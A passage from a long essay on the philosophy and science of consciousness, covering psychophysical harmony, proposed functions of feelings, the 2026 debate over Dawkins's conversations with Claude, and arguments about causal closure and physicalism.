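Philosophers now often treat James's question as part of a wider puzzle that Cutter and Crummett call psychophysical harmony, the apparently lucky way experiences fit with behaviour and with one another. Cutter and Crummett accept the usual evolutionary account of why burns hurt, but point out that it assumes pain goes with avoidance. Biologists can reasonably assume this, but a philosopher who wants to know why it is so needs a different explanation.

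Some examples have nothing to do with pain. When people reach for a ball, they experience something round, though the laws linking physical states to experiences might have given them an experience of a triangle or random static. People also say, correctly, that a reddish experience is more like an orange one than a green one. If the laws had swapped some of these color experiences, people might have said the same thing and been wrong.

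Cutter and Crummett illustrate the puzzle with a machine that prints words and makes sounds. It makes a high-pitched noise just before it prints "HIGH", a loud one before "LOUD", and a rising tone before "RISING". A common cause inside the machine would explain why each word always comes with the same sound, but not why the sounds fit the words. Discovering that the sounds influence the printing would not help much either, since high notes might instead have made the machine choose letters near the end of the alphabet.

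Epiphenomenalists propose that feelings and behaviour have a common cause in the brain, and interactionists add that feelings influence behaviour. Neither kind of dualist can explain why harmful things hurt without also specifying the right laws. Saad concludes that this harmony poses no special problem for epiphenomenalists.

One response to the puzzle is that a feeling is bad only because people dislike it. On this view, if people had recoiled from the feeling now called pleasure, that feeling would have been bad, so there is no lucky match between bad feelings and avoidance to explain. Cutter and Crummett reply that if dislike is itself a feeling, the question becomes why that feeling goes with avoidance. If dislike is only a matter of behaviour, a mind without a body could have exactly the experience of a torture victim without anything bad happening to it, which they find impossible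 to believe. The case is far-fetched, but it shows how implausible it is that the badness of agony depends on how the body moves.

Cutter and Crummett conclude that harmony is strong evidence for God, because a good creator would have a reason to choose laws that let creatures act sensibly on their feelings, whereas nothing would favour such laws in a purposeless universe. In an example they call artificial, harmony is 50 times as likely if God exists as it is under atheism, and someone initially considers God's existence a tenth as likely as atheism. Bayes's rule gives 1/10 × 50 = 5, so this person should then consider God's existence five times as likely as atheism.

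Cutter and Crummett revive the prearranged harmony that James set aside, but their result depends heavily on the starting odds. Someone who began by thinking God's existence a thousandth as likely as atheism would end up at only 1 in 20. Critics can also cite suffering as evidence against God's existence, and Mørch gives this as one reason to look for another explanation. Cutter and Crummett allow that harmony would be equally good evidence for some views without a traditional God, such as the view that the universe naturally tends towards what is valuable.

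Saad objects that if only living things are conscious, nearly all the matter in the universe has no experiences, so a designer who wanted harmony could have created far more of it. This objection has some force if the designer wants as much harmony as possible, but less if the designer has other aims.

A multiverse does not easily explain why harmful things hurt. Some physicists and philosophers suggest that there are many universes with different laws, and that people find themselves in one that allows life because they could not exist in the others. Mørch points out, as do Cutter and Crummett, that this reasoning does not carry over to pain, because people who enjoyed burns and hated food could still be alive to notice it as long as they avoided burns and ate.

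Saad earlier proposed a law of nature under which each experience causes whatever physical state is the most fitting response to it. Pain would lead to avoidance because pain gives people a reason to avoid it. Such a law would directly explain why experiences match the responses they cause, but Saad now stresses that it raises the question of why nature has this law and not one of the many that would produce no such match. The law is also unlike any fundamental law that physicists have found.

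In his 2022 paper, Saad argues that harmony supports panpsychism, the view that consciousness is everywhere in nature. If rocks or stars have experiences, most of those experiences probably don't fit anything they do. Human and animal harmony would then be a rare exception, like one winning ticket in a large lottery. A sceptic may answer that extra players make it more likely that somebody wins, but not that a particular person does. Saad replies that lottery players know how the draw works, while people don't have similar knowledge of how they came to be among the creatures with harmonious experiences. His proposal also depends on minds that nobody knows how to detect, which is a lot to assume in order to explain why burns hurt.

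In *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony*, Schmid raises the more basic question of why the psychophysical laws fit the universe well enough to produce any experiences at all. If the only such law linked pain to a physical state that never occurs, there would be no pain, and natural selection could not create it.

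## Do feelings do anything that unfelt processing could not?

Selection can have favoured feelings for their own effects only if feelings helped the animals that had them. Biologists who think selection did favour them for this reason have to say how they helped, and many also try to show that unfelt processing could not have helped equally well. Whether it could have is an empirical question about organisms built differently from conscious animals, not about the zombies of philosophical thought experiments, which are physically identical to people.

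### What might feelings be for?

A 2025 theme issue of *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B*, edited by Fitch and colleagues, collects answers from 28 scholars, several of whom connect feelings with learning. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025) argue in *Consciousness* that consciousness evolved together with an open-ended form of learning, in which an animal can combine information from several senses, remember it and attach a value to it. They find this ability in all vertebrates, some arthropods, and molluscs such as the octopus. Once animals could choose things they consciously perceived and liked, their choices also shaped how other animals evolved, for example by favouring better-camouflaged prey and mates with more attractive displays.

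Léa Moncoucy and her co-authors suggest that feelings began as rough signals of what was good for an animal and then became goals in themselves. Animals don't know how many offspring an action will bring them, but they can pursue pleasure and avoid pain. They may even pursue pleasure too much, since some pleasures harm them. Fruit flies that have had no chance to mate, for example, seek out alcohol even though it shortens their lives.

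Other contributors think feelings help animals choose between competing needs. An animal that is hungry, thirsty and near a predator must compare three different problems. Simon Brown and Jonathan Birch develop an older idea that pleasantness and unpleasantness act as a common currency for such decisions. A hermit crab that finds a new shell decides flexibly whether to leave its old one, and whether to fight if the new one is occupied. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* also makes trade-offs, but Brown and Birch think its behaviour is rigid enough not to require feelings.

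Kristin Andrews and Noam Miller propose that feelings kept animals together as their behaviour became harder to predict, because separation from the group felt bad and rejoining it felt good. They point out that many species will put up with bodily pain to end social pain. Jonathan Crystal focuses on memory instead. Experiments suggest that rats can replay past events in order, which would let them use details that had not seemed important at the time.

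These proposals identify useful abilities, but showing that the abilities require feelings is harder. Bacteria make simple trade-offs too, and a computer can reduce several competing needs to one number. In *The function(s) of consciousness revisited*, Lacalli considers whether every such function might have an unconscious counterpart that produces the same behaviour using the same amount of metabolic energy. If so, biologists could explain how consciousness might have evolved but not why it did.

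Lacalli suggests one exception, conscious control of gaze. He supposes that many small groups of neurons each produce one point of the visual scene, and that a group's physical position affects where its point appears. Awareness of the scene could then direct the eyes in a way that no earlier reflex could. His proposal is more specific than most, but it rests on an unproven theory of how brains produce experience. A camera can also turn towards whatever stands out in an image, so Lacalli needs evidence that brains had no equally efficient way of doing this without experience.

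### Mikhalevich's three problems

Mikhalevich, who also wrote for the theme issue, thinks that proposals of this kind face three connected problems.

She first questions the assumption that consciousness is an adaptation. Nichols and Grantham inferred that consciousness has a function from its complexity and the demands it places on the organism, but she argues that nobody has independent evidence of either. Consciousness may seem complex only because people value their own experiences. She would rather researchers asked how consciousness evolved than what its adaptive function is, because asking about its function assumes that it isn't a by-product.

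Researchers have no agreed test for consciousness in other species. If they knew its function, they could look for it in animals that had faced the relevant problems. But to discover the function, they need to compare conscious animals with unconscious ones, which requires already knowing which are which. Mikhalevich discusses Birch's suggestion of starting with a provisional list of likely signs and revising it as evidence comes in. Physicists overcame a similar difficulty when they developed thermometers before they fully understood temperature, though they could at least check their instruments against each other.

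Her remaining problem is how to divide an animal into traits. Many proposals about pleasure and pain concern valence, the degree to which an animal registers something as good or bad for it. Some philosophers think valence is always felt. Others, including Peter Carruthers, think it represents value and can do so without feeling. Some snails and slugs have a circuit that labels sensory input as rewarding or aversive and prompts approach or avoidance, but Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt suspect it has too few neurons to produce feelings. If they are right, valence can guide behaviour without being felt, so evidence that valence is useful isn't by itself evidence that feelings are useful.

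Showing that valence is always felt would not be enough to establish that the feeling is useful, either. Mikhalevich imagines that all bird feathers are blue through some quirk of development. Birds with feathers of another colour would still fly just as well. Someone who thinks that feelings are useful must show that they resemble the hollowness that makes real feathers light, rather than the blueness of the imagined ones.

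She makes a similar point about global workspace theory. According to the theory, mental states compete, and the brain makes the winners available to many of its systems at once. Sharing information this way is probably useful. But as far as anyone knows, information can be widely available without being felt, so the theory does not establish that the feeling contributes anything.

### Learning to expect a puff of air

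Experimenters can get closer to the question by comparing what people do with and without awareness. The neuroscientists Robert Clark and Larry Squire reported a well-known attempt in their 1998 paper *Classical Conditioning and Brain Systems*. Volunteers watched a silent film while hearing two sounds. One sound signalled a puff of air to the eye, and people can learn to blink before it arrives.

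In delay conditioning, the sound was still playing when the puff came. In trace conditioning, a silent gap of half a second to a second separated them. Clark and Squire then questioned the volunteers to find out who had noticed the pattern. People learned to blink in delay conditioning whether or not they had noticed it, but only those who had noticed it learned in trace conditioning. Patients with amnesia caused by damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed to form new conscious memories, learned normally in delay conditioning but failed at trace conditioning.

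This suggests that the brain can link two overlapping events without awareness but needs awareness to link events separated by a gap. However, in 2011 Peter Lovibond and colleagues reported that volunteers who had not noticed the pattern failed to learn which sound mattered even in delay conditioning, where the events overlap. If so, awareness matters more than Clark and Squire thought, but the two procedures do not differ in whether they require it.

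Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues found in 2009 that some patients in a vegetative or minimally conscious state could learn through trace conditioning, while healthy people under the anaesthetic propofol could not. The researchers took this as a sign that the patients were partly conscious, but a sceptic could equally conclude that trace conditioning does not require consciousness. This is an example of Mikhalevich's measurement problem, because choosing between the two readings requires another way to tell whether the patients were conscious.

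These experiments also tested a kind of awareness that has little to do with pain. Clark and Squire asked whether people *knew* that the sound predicted the puff. Presumably everyone felt the puff, including those who learned nothing. A better test of feelings would hide the stimulus. Skora and colleagues did this in experiments that Moncoucy and her co-authors cite. Volunteers had to learn when to respond to images shown too briefly to see, and they failed. But in 2008, Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues reported that people could learn from hidden images in a similar task. Unseen images also produce weaker brain activity, so even a consistent failure might be due to the weak signal.

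### Seeing without the experience of seeing

Blindsight seems to offer a more dramatic comparison. Patients with this condition, which results from damage to the visual cortex, guess accurately about things they say they can't see. Nicholas Humphrey worked with a monkey named Helen after surgeons had removed her visual cortex. She came to use her eyes to guide her movements surprisingly well, presumably through older visual pathways beneath the cortex. Humphrey concluded that animals can use visual information in fairly sophisticated ways without visual experience.

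Unfelt processing may still lack something. In 2007, Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey tested this on G.Y., a man with blindsight. He had to decide whether a pattern had appeared in his blind field, then bet either a small or a larger sum on his answer. He was right in about 70 per cent of 200 trials, so at even odds he could expect to gain 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of whatever he staked, and should always have bet the larger sum. But he did so on only about half of his correct answers.

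G.Y.'s brain evidently had the information, but he didn't trust it enough to profit from it. This fits the idea that experience helps people judge what they know and use it in deliberate decisions. *Unconscious by default?* (Fleming, 2026) lists such self-monitoring, agency and the wide availability of information among the functions that researchers have linked to consciousness by contrasting conscious with unconscious processing.

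Critics of the betting method note that someone who dislikes losing money may bet cautiously despite having some awareness. The philosopher Ian Phillips went further in 2021, arguing that people with blindsight have faint, abnormal visual experiences that they are reluctant to call seeing. If he is right, studies of blindsight compare poor conscious vision with normal conscious vision, so they don't show what vision can do without experience.

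Even if Phillips is wrong, G.Y. had lost brain tissue as well as experience, and the missing tissue might be what people use to judge their own accuracy. The same problem arose with people born unable to feel pain, who lack the usual nerve signal as well as the feeling. Experiments on awareness improve on those cases because they can compare one person's responses to seen and unseen things, but the brain activity still differs between the two. These experiments can show that processing accompanied by experience does more than other processing, but they can't separate the effects of the experience from those of the processing.

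### Does unconscious processing do all the work?

Psychologists draw opposite conclusions from this sort of evidence. Halligan and Oakley (2021), in *Giving Up on Consciousness as the Ghost in the Machine*, argue that fast, efficient unconscious systems do everything people usually credit to consciousness. These systems also produce a running "personal narrative", which a person experiences as thoughts, feelings and decisions. On their account, the evolutionary advantage comes from sharing the contents of this narrative with other people, and awareness passively accompanies the narrative without contributing anything.

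Part of their case is that people don't know how they do most things. A minute of speech may involve 10,000 to 15,000 nerve and muscle events, and speakers are unaware of nearly all of them. Thoughts and emotions arrive already formed. People can also be wrong about what they control. In automatic writing, for example, a person writes but feels that the hand's movement is simply happening.

This evidence shows that awareness does not manage the details of behaviour, but awareness could still influence what people try to do, just as a passenger can choose a taxi's destination without knowing how the engine works. Halligan and Oakley also reason that because awareness depends entirely on the brain, it has no function separate from the brain, just as digestion does not exist apart from the workings of the gut. But digestion keeps animals alive. If awareness is related to the brain as digestion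 is to the gut, awareness may be just as useful, as a physicalist would expect.

Baumeister, Lau and colleagues (2018), in *On the Necessity of Consciousness for Sophisticated Human Action*, defend the contrary view. They rely on an earlier review of experiments in which researchers changed people's conscious thoughts and then measured their behavior. People who imagined an action became more likely to perform it, and mental practice improved athletic skill. Planning exactly when and how to act made people more likely to carry out their intentions. Negotiators usually did better when they imagined the other side's point of view.

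Baumeister and his co-authors accept that these effects are mostly indirect. People often perform a practised movement worse when they pay close attention to it, and none of the experiments showed that consciousness could produce behaviour by itself. They think consciousness is most useful well before an action, when people imagine several possible futures and choose between them. A cause need not be sufficient on its own. A particular murder might not have happened without the intention to kill, even though that intention would have led to nothing without a weapon and an opportunity.

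The experiments make it hard to believe that planning and imagining have no effect. But telling people to imagine something changes their brain activity as well as their experience, and Baumeister and colleagues acknowledge that the two occur together. An epiphenomenalist would say that the brain activity alone improved the athletes' performance. The research also concerns thoughts that people can put into words. A fish in pain may have no such thoughts, so evidence that planning helps negotiators reveals little about what pain does for fish.

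Baumeister and his co-authors also argue that conscious thought uses too much energy to have evolved without large benefits. Like Nichols and Grantham's argument from the resources neural tissue requires, this gives a reason to think that the brain activity is useful, but not that the experience accompanying it is. *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?* notes that when two ways of processing information give the same results, selection will favour the one that uses less energy. To apply this to feelings, biologists would need to know how much energy an unfelt alternative would have used.

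### Dawkins and the "competent zombies"

In the spring of 2026, the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins drew wide attention to the question with an essay in the online magazine UnHerd about his long conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI chatbot. He was inclined to think Claude was conscious. But if it wasn't, he asked, what was consciousness for? A creature without feelings could apparently do what conscious creatures do, so why had natural selection not just produced "competent zombies"? He offered three possible answers, which the biologist Jerry Coyne quotes and discusses in *Dawkins* (2026), a post on his blog, Why Evolution Is True.

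One answer was Huxley's, that consciousness is a by-product, like the steam whistle on a locomotive. Dawkins compared it to a computer that was built for arithmetic but is also good at languages and chess. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because a computer's skill at chess has effects, such as winning games, while Huxley thought consciousness had none. Coyne thought Huxley's answer was possible, but that the appearance of consciousness in animals that evolved later suggested it gave them an advantage. This is weak evidence, because a by-product of complex brains would also have appeared late.

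Dawkins's second answer was that pain has to be "unimpeachably painful", or animals would overrule it. If an injury raised a painless warning flag in the brain, an animal might ignore it for the sake of some pleasure and, for example, keep collecting honey despite lethal bee stings. Coyne thought this made a lot of sense. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, replying to Dawkins in The Nerve, called it "not a bad idea", but added that researchers still have no good answer about what consciousness is for.

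Dawkins's idea explains why a warning should be powerful, but not why it should be felt. A nervous system could give priority to an unfelt signal, much as a spinal reflex pulls a hand away before the person decides to move it. Pain is also less absolute than Dawkins's phrase implies. People clean their wounds even though it hurts, and an animal that could never act despite pain would sometimes starve or fail to escape. Pain seems to weigh heavily against other motives, but it does not always override them. This makes Dawkins's answer similar to Brown and Birch's common currency, and it leaves the same question of whether the currency has to be felt.

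His third answer was that there may be two ways of being competent. Life on Earth might have evolved the conscious way, while life on another planet evolved an unconscious one that works equally well. Coyne objected that if the two are equivalent, genes for consciousness would have no advantage. But selection compares only variants that occur in a population. Suppose the members of some ancient species raised an average of 2.0 young, and a mutation that made injuries hurt increased this to 2.2. The mutation would spread, even if another mutation, which never occurred, would have had the same effect by producing an unfelt warning. Similarly, bats and birds evolved different wings, and each kind is useful even though the other exists.

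The other replies mostly concerned whether Claude was conscious. A writer in Quillette's *The Claude Delusion* (2026) did answer the question, saying that consciousness is for getting glucose into bodies, and so for survival and reproduction. Animals do need glucose, but this does not explain how feelings help them get it, and bacteria take in glucose too, presumably without feeling anything. In *Richard Dawkins Discovers AI and Philosophy* (2026), the neurologist Steven Novella pointed out that philosophers had discussed such zombies for decades. He also suggested other possible functions. For example, experiences may feel different from memories so that people do not confuse the two.

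### Why a chatbot settles so little

Dawkins's question has force only if Claude has no feelings, and nobody has shown whether it does. Seth thinks it very probably has none. He notes that programs like Claude learn from a large proportion of everything people have written, including people's many discussions of their own experiences, so they would talk impressively about consciousness whether or not they were conscious. In *Richard Dawkins and The Claude Delusion*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused Dawkins of arguing from personal incredulity. Haggstrom defended Dawkins in *On AI consciousness, the Turing test, solipsism and Richard Dawkins' new essay*, arguing that nobody knows which things are conscious. Fleming considers flat statements on either side dubious.

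Conversation may be an especially poor guide to consciousness. According to *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness*, another paper in the theme issue, researchers who rely on verbal reports risk overlooking consciousness in animals, which cannot give them, and overestimating it in language models.

Baumeister and his co-authors wrote that consciousness is apparently required for integrating words into sentences and stories. If Claude lacks feelings, that can't be true of every possible system, though it might still be true of human brains. Defector's *The Claude Delusion* would favor the view that Claude lacks feelings, and that it was just an accident that for a long time only conscious creatures produced grammatical text.

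Animals, including people, might use feelings to do something that a computer does by other means. Fitch and colleagues compare research on consciousness with research on flight. Helicopters fly without feathers, but flight feathers still generate lift for a bird, and biologists discovered how by studying birds. A trait's uses can also change. Feathers evolved before powered flight, and flightless ostriches still have them.

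Claude's abilities are also not the ones that most of these proposals attribute to feelings. It has no body to injure and never has to choose between eating and hiding. A robot would be a more relevant test if it learned from damage, weighed damage against other needs, and kept itself running for years on as little energy as an animal uses. If engineers built one and could somehow establish that it felt nothing, they would have shown that protecting a body does not require pain, but biologists would still have to find out whether animals use pain to do it.

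## If feelings have effects, must they be physical?

Even if epiphenomenalism is false and pain helps animals survive by changing what they do, the selection argument still requires the premise that anything with physical effects is itself physical. Popper and Eccles accepted that feelings have physical effects but denied that this makes them physical, and nothing in the theory of natural selection contradicts them.

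### Selection for a non-physical cause

Imagine an animal with a cluster of neurons that becomes active when something burns its skin. This activity produces a non-physical pain under one psychophysical law. The pain then makes certain motor neurons slightly more likely to fire under a second law, so the animal escapes sooner. A mutation that enlarges the cluster causes worse pain and a faster escape, and the animals that carry it raise more young. This case meets all of Lewontin's conditions, although the genes build only the neurons. Selection has likewise shaped birds' wings to suit the air, although birds don't inherit the air.

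However, the non-physical cause must be lawful. If a mind moved the body in ways unrelated to inherited brain structure, the resulting differences in how well animals escaped would have a heritability of zero. The breeder's equation would then give R = 0 × S = 0, so the next generation would be no better at escaping, however many lives such minds had saved. Selection could still have shaped a mind that depends on the brain and acts back on it by fixed laws.

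### Papineau's causal argument

To exclude a lawful, non-physical hurt, the selection argument has to borrow the principle of causal closure. The philosopher David Papineau set out the best-known argument of this kind in 2002. It has three premises:

1. Conscious events have physical effects.
2. Every physical effect has a complete cause in a purely physical history.
3. The physical effects of conscious events do not always have two separate complete causes.

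Papineau concludes that conscious events are physical. If the pain of a burn helps send someone to the cold tap, and events in the nerves and muscles are enough to send them there, then the pain must be part of those physical events, unless the action has two separate sufficient causes. James and Popper used evolution to try to show that feelings have effects. Evolution doesn't bear on whether the physical causes are sufficient or whether the action has a second sufficient cause, so the evidence on those points has to come from elsewhere.

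Philosophers call an event overdetermined if it has two separate causes, each sufficient on its own, as when two assassins shoot the same person through the heart at the same instant. A few philosophers think that feelings and brain states always produce their effects in this way. Papineau objects, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007), that there is no other example in nature of effects that always have two complete causes. Darwinians have a further reason to dislike the idea. If the neurons alone would have moved the hand, an animal that felt no pain would have moved its hand too, and selection could not have favoured the animal that felt something.

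The conclusion also depends on what "physical" means. *A defence of the via negativa argument for physicalism* (Montero and Papineau, 2005) discusses a dilemma posed by the philosopher Carl Hempel. If "physical" means what physicists recognise today, the second premise is probably false, because future physicists will probably correct today's theories. If it means whatever a finished physics would include, nobody knows what the premise claims. Montero and Papineau avoid the dilemma by letting "physical" mean "not fundamentally mental". The argument then shows that pain consists of ingredients that are not themselves mental, which is less than many people expect from the word "physical".

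It does not show that every pain is the same kind of brain state either. An octopus and a person might both be in pain despite having very different nervous systems. Many physicalists therefore think different physical states can make up, or "realise", the same feeling. Critics such as the philosopher Jaegwon Kim object that if pain is a different property from the brain state that realises it, the walk to the tap has two causes again. Defenders reply that the pain and the brain state are not separate in the way the assassins are, because once the brain state exists, the pain requires nothing more.

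Some physicalists go further and treat the feeling, rather than the brain state, as the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a pigeon that pecks at a crimson tile. If it would have pecked at any red tile, the cause is the redness, not the exact shade. Similarly, suppose someone in pain walks to the tap. If they would have gone whichever brain state had realised the pain, but would not have gone without the pain, then the pain is the cause. This is awkward for physicalists, because the walk then seems to lack a physical cause, contrary to closure. Papineau responds by restating closure without the word "cause", as the claim that earlier physical conditions and the laws of physics determine every physical event, or at least its probability.

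### The evidence for closure

Physicists have not always believed in closure. In the early seventeenth century, many thought that one body could affect another only by hitting it, and Leibniz later concluded that Descartes's non-physical mind could not move anything. Newton's followers accepted forces that work without contact, and early Newtonians listed mental forces alongside magnetism and gravity. The possibilities narrowed again in the middle of the nineteenth century, when physicists accepted the conservation of energy. A mental force was still possible if it followed strict laws and conserved energy, and many scientists of the time believed that mental processes store a "nervous energy" that actions release. So when James attacked the automaton theory in 1879, physics had not ruled out feelings that cause physical movement.

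The strongest evidence came later, from physiology. Twentieth-century researchers studied nerve cells in detail and found nothing that required forces beyond those that act outside living bodies. By the middle of the century, only a minority of scientists believed in special mental forces, and philosophers began to publish arguments for physicalism based on closure.

Quantum theory gives only probabilities for some events, but a non-physical mind could affect which outcomes occur only by changing those probabilities. Suppose the physical conditions give a nerve ending a 30 per cent chance of releasing its chemical messenger, and a non-physical hurt raises this to 40 per cent. The physical conditions alone would then not fix the chance, so closure would be false.

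The smaller such an effect is, the more trials it would take to detect. If an experimenter could recreate the conditions exactly and counted a difference of three standard errors as a detection, detecting a rise from 30 to 40 per cent would take about 190 trials. Detecting a rise from 30 to 30.1 per cent would take about 1.9 million.

The evidence for closure is mainly that nobody has found exceptions. Montero and Papineau acknowledge that this can mean little if the search would have missed them. Someone who has visited a cellar only during the day, for example, has no good evidence that it contains no bats. Physiologists might likewise have used methods that could not detect special mental causes. Montero and Papineau reply that nobody has found such causes by any other method either.

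Their reply is reasonable, but the search has covered only a small part of what brains do. Kent (2016) estimates in *Quanta and Qualia* that the brain's 10¹¹ neurons fire about 100 times a second on average, which makes 10¹³ signals a second. Nobody has compared all the signals in a working human brain with the predictions of physics. The evidence counts strongly against large mental forces but much less against tiny ones.

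### Closure with a gap in the middle

A version of closure can also be true but too weak to support Papineau's argument. Suppose brain activity causes a non-physical feeling of pain, which then causes the walk to the tap. The brain activity is arguably a sufficient physical cause of the walk, since it brings about everything that follows, including the pain. So a principle that requires only a sufficient physical cause at some earlier time would allow interactionism.

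*Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism* argues that some forms of dualism, on which minds emerge from nature and then have effects of their own, are consistent with the strongest plausibly defensible closure principles. *Emergence, Downwards Causation and the Completeness of Physics* agrees that the standard principles don't rule out such effects. It proposes a stronger principle that does, but that principle needs more evidence. Papineau's second premise requires a "purely physical" history, so it is also strong enough to rule out a non-physical link in the chain. Supporting it requires evidence that the chain is physical at every point, not just that it begins with the brain.

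Other critics doubt that physics has anything to do with causes. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* denies that the laws of physics imply closure, partly because absences can be causes. If a thief takes a fire extinguisher and a house burns down, the extinguisher's absence helps explain the damage, although the absence exerted no force on anything. *Causal Stance* (2026) argues that physics has no definition of "physical causal closure". It adopts an account of causation on which one could change an effect by changing its cause, but not the reverse. The laws relating physical states at different times lack this one-way character.

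These are good reasons to word closure more carefully, but they do little to help interactionists. *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness* (2025) also treats causal closure as undefined in physics, yet holds that only physical states determine changes in physical states. If that is true, a non-physical pain cannot alter any movement, whether or not we call this determination causation.

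### Is closure unscientific?

Kleiner and Hartmann (2021) object in *The Closure of the Physical, Consciousness and Scientific Practice* that if closure is true, no experiment can distinguish between two theories of consciousness that respect it.

They begin with the fact that scientists can use a result only if something stores or transmits it. Whatever does so is physical, such as magnetised regions on a hard disk, ink on paper or the sound waves of a spoken answer. Suppose that one theory links pain with activity at the front of the brain and another links it with activity at the back, but neither changes anything in the scientific account of the physical world. Both theories then accept the same neurons firing, the same finger pressing a button and the same pattern on the disk. If P stands for all the physical events and d(P) for the data they leave behind, then:

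data allowed by the first theory = d(P) = data allowed by the second theory

Introspection does not help, because people have to report what they find, and reports are physical too. Kleiner and Hartmann call closure "unscientific" for this reason. They want theories of consciousness to state how consciousness affects reports, even if that changes how natural science describes the brain.

The proof does not show that closure is false, since the world may contain questions that experiments cannot answer. Researchers can also do more than its conclusion suggests. If a theory predicts activity at the front of the brain whenever someone reports pain, a report without that activity refutes the prediction, and Kleiner and Hartmann accept that experiments can expose such errors. But when the front and the back are both active, the data cannot show which activity the pain belongs to. Researchers can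 choose between theories by assuming that people's reports are mostly accurate, but the experiment does not test that assumption.

### Feeling as the inside of matter

Someone who accepts closure and believes that feelings have effects need not be an ordinary physicalist. Russellian monists, named after the philosopher Bertrand Russell, hold that physics describes only what things do. A particle's charge, for example, is its tendency to attract some particles and repel others. Similarly, the rules of chess define how a bishop moves, but not what it is made of. Russellian monists think that matter also has an inner nature, which physicists describe only from outside, and that feelings are part of that nature.

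On this view, a physicist who traces the walk to the tap through the brain has included every cause but has not described what the causes are like in themselves. The hurt is part of the inner nature of the brain activity that moves the legs, so it has effects without adding a force or a second complete cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the view is increasingly popular among philosophers who think that consciousness goes beyond the physical.

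Selection poses no special problem for Russellian monism, because when selection changes how brains work, it also changes how their inner natures combine. But philosophers disagree about whether the view is a form of physicalism. By Montero and Papineau's definition, the view is not physicalist if the inner nature of matter is fundamentally mental. Feelings would then have effects without being physical, even though physics is closed.

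Russellian monists also have to explain how the inner natures of many particles combine into a single pain. Unless they adopt something like the phenomenal powers view, they can't explain any better than other physicalists or dualists why the inner nature of avoidance is painful rather than pleasant.

### Kent's case for new laws

The physicist Adrian Kent would rather give up the completeness of known physics. His *Night Thoughts of a Quantum Physicist* (1999) introduced the problem with a film by Krzysztof Kieślowski. A computer scientist and his son use weather reports to calculate that the ice on a lake will bear the boy's weight. They forget the fire that a homeless man keeps burning beside the water, with tragic results. Kent did not share the director's religious outlook, but he thought that physicists, too, might be leaving something out of their predictions by omitting consciousness.

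Kent gives a more detailed argument in *Quanta and Qualia*. Suppose a complete physical theory predicts everything a brain does without mentioning experience. Experience then makes no difference to behaviour, and could be almost anything. A person running from a tiger might feel nothing, or be aware only of some property of the particles in their kneecaps. In fact, people are aware of the tiger. Kent combines this match between awareness and danger with the match James noted between pain and harm, and concludes that experience is not an epiphenomenon.

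Kent also argues that known physics cannot explain experience, partly because people experience so little of what their brains do. Deciding whether a string of letters is a word may involve only about 100 bits of information a second, compared with the brain's 10¹³ signals. A theory of consciousness would need a rule for which information enters experience, and Kent thinks no such rule follows from the known laws of physics.

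If experience affects matter and does not follow from the known laws of physics, those laws may be incomplete. Brains would then sometimes behave slightly differently from what quantum theory predicts. Many physicalists reject Kent's claim that experience does not follow from known physics. Russellian monists can accept the claim and still expect no deviations, because on their view the inner nature of matter produces exactly the behaviour that physicists already describe. Kent counts the arguments for panpsychism, a closely related view, among the reasons to expect new laws, but this kind of Russellian monism gives no such reason.

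Kent acknowledges another difficulty, which is essentially Corabi's objection. Any equations linking experience and matter might work just as well if painful states became pleasurable and pleasurable ones painful. He had no solution in 2016, and in a later essay, *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, he wrote that he was still struggling even to sketch a theory that would explain why consciousness seems so well adapted. He continues because this approach might at least produce new data.

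In the later essay he gave a probability of 0.2 to new physical laws connected with consciousness. He counted against them that current physics describes living creatures very well, so any new effects would have to be very subtle. He also cited a proposal to test the implications of James's argument by looking for deviations from quantum theory on a quantum computer, where experimenters can easily repeat a calculation many times and compare the outputs with the predicted probabilities. But hardware errors also affect the outputs, and if the results agreed perfectly with quantum theory, that might be because the computer felt nothing. Kent also mentioned experiments on living organisms, which seem closer to the question James raised.

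Suppose one of these experiments found a new law linking pain to the movement of matter. Physicists might call pain physical because their theory now included it, as it includes electric charge. But if the law treated pain as fundamental, Montero and Papineau would have to call it non-physical, and closure in their sense would be false.

### Lacalli's electromagnetic fields

Lacalli uses a thought experiment about the electromagnetic fields of active neurons to show how a feeling could have effects without any new physics. He imagines an animal with two nerve pathways that produce similar behaviour. In one, neurons communicate only through their connections. In the other, some neurons also generate a field that directly affects nearby neurons (ephaptic coupling). If the field improves the animal's behaviour, selection will strengthen it over many generations until the first pathway hardly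 matters.

Selection will also refine the field's waveform, its pattern of rises and falls. Lacalli then supposes that some waveforms *are* conscious sensations. Such a sensation would be physical, would affect behaviour, and would have evolved because of its effects. The animal would still have no conscious control over its actions, because selection over generations, not the animal's own choices, would have produced the improvement.

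The example shows that the steps of the selection argument are consistent with one another, but it assumes that waveforms and sensations are identical. Lacalli points out that an unfelt field might activate the pathway equally well. One possible answer is that animals feel every field above a certain strength, so no unfelt alternative exists. Nobody knows whether this is true, or how much ephaptic coupling matters in real brains.

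Lacalli also accepts that how the sensation feels doesn't matter in this pathway. The right waveform would work whether it hurt or tickled, and several pathways could use the same sensation. So this example leaves James's question about burns unanswered. Lacalli suggests that selection could shape how a sensation feels in a different kind of pathway, where conscious sensations adjust an animal's reflexes during its life by changing the connections between neurons. He is not sure that either kind of pathway exists.

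### Ukachoke's information without forces

In *The causal efficacy of consciousness*, the neurologist Ukachoke (2026) tries to give feelings a role that needs neither a field nor a new law. In one example, a jug of hot water spills onto someone's foot. As with the hand on the stove, the foot jerks away before the pain begins, so the pain cannot be the cause. But afterwards the person can compare the pain with earlier ones, remember it and tell someone that it burns. Ukachoke argues that the brain needs information about what the pain is like to do these things, and that the pain provides it.

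The pain exerts no force, so the neurons do all the mechanical work and the causal closure of physics is not violated. Ukachoke compares this to written instructions, which can change what a reader does even though information exerts no force. Ukachoke accepts that pain is not a cause if a cause must exert a force. Pain is a cause only in the wider sense that the outcome would have been different without it.

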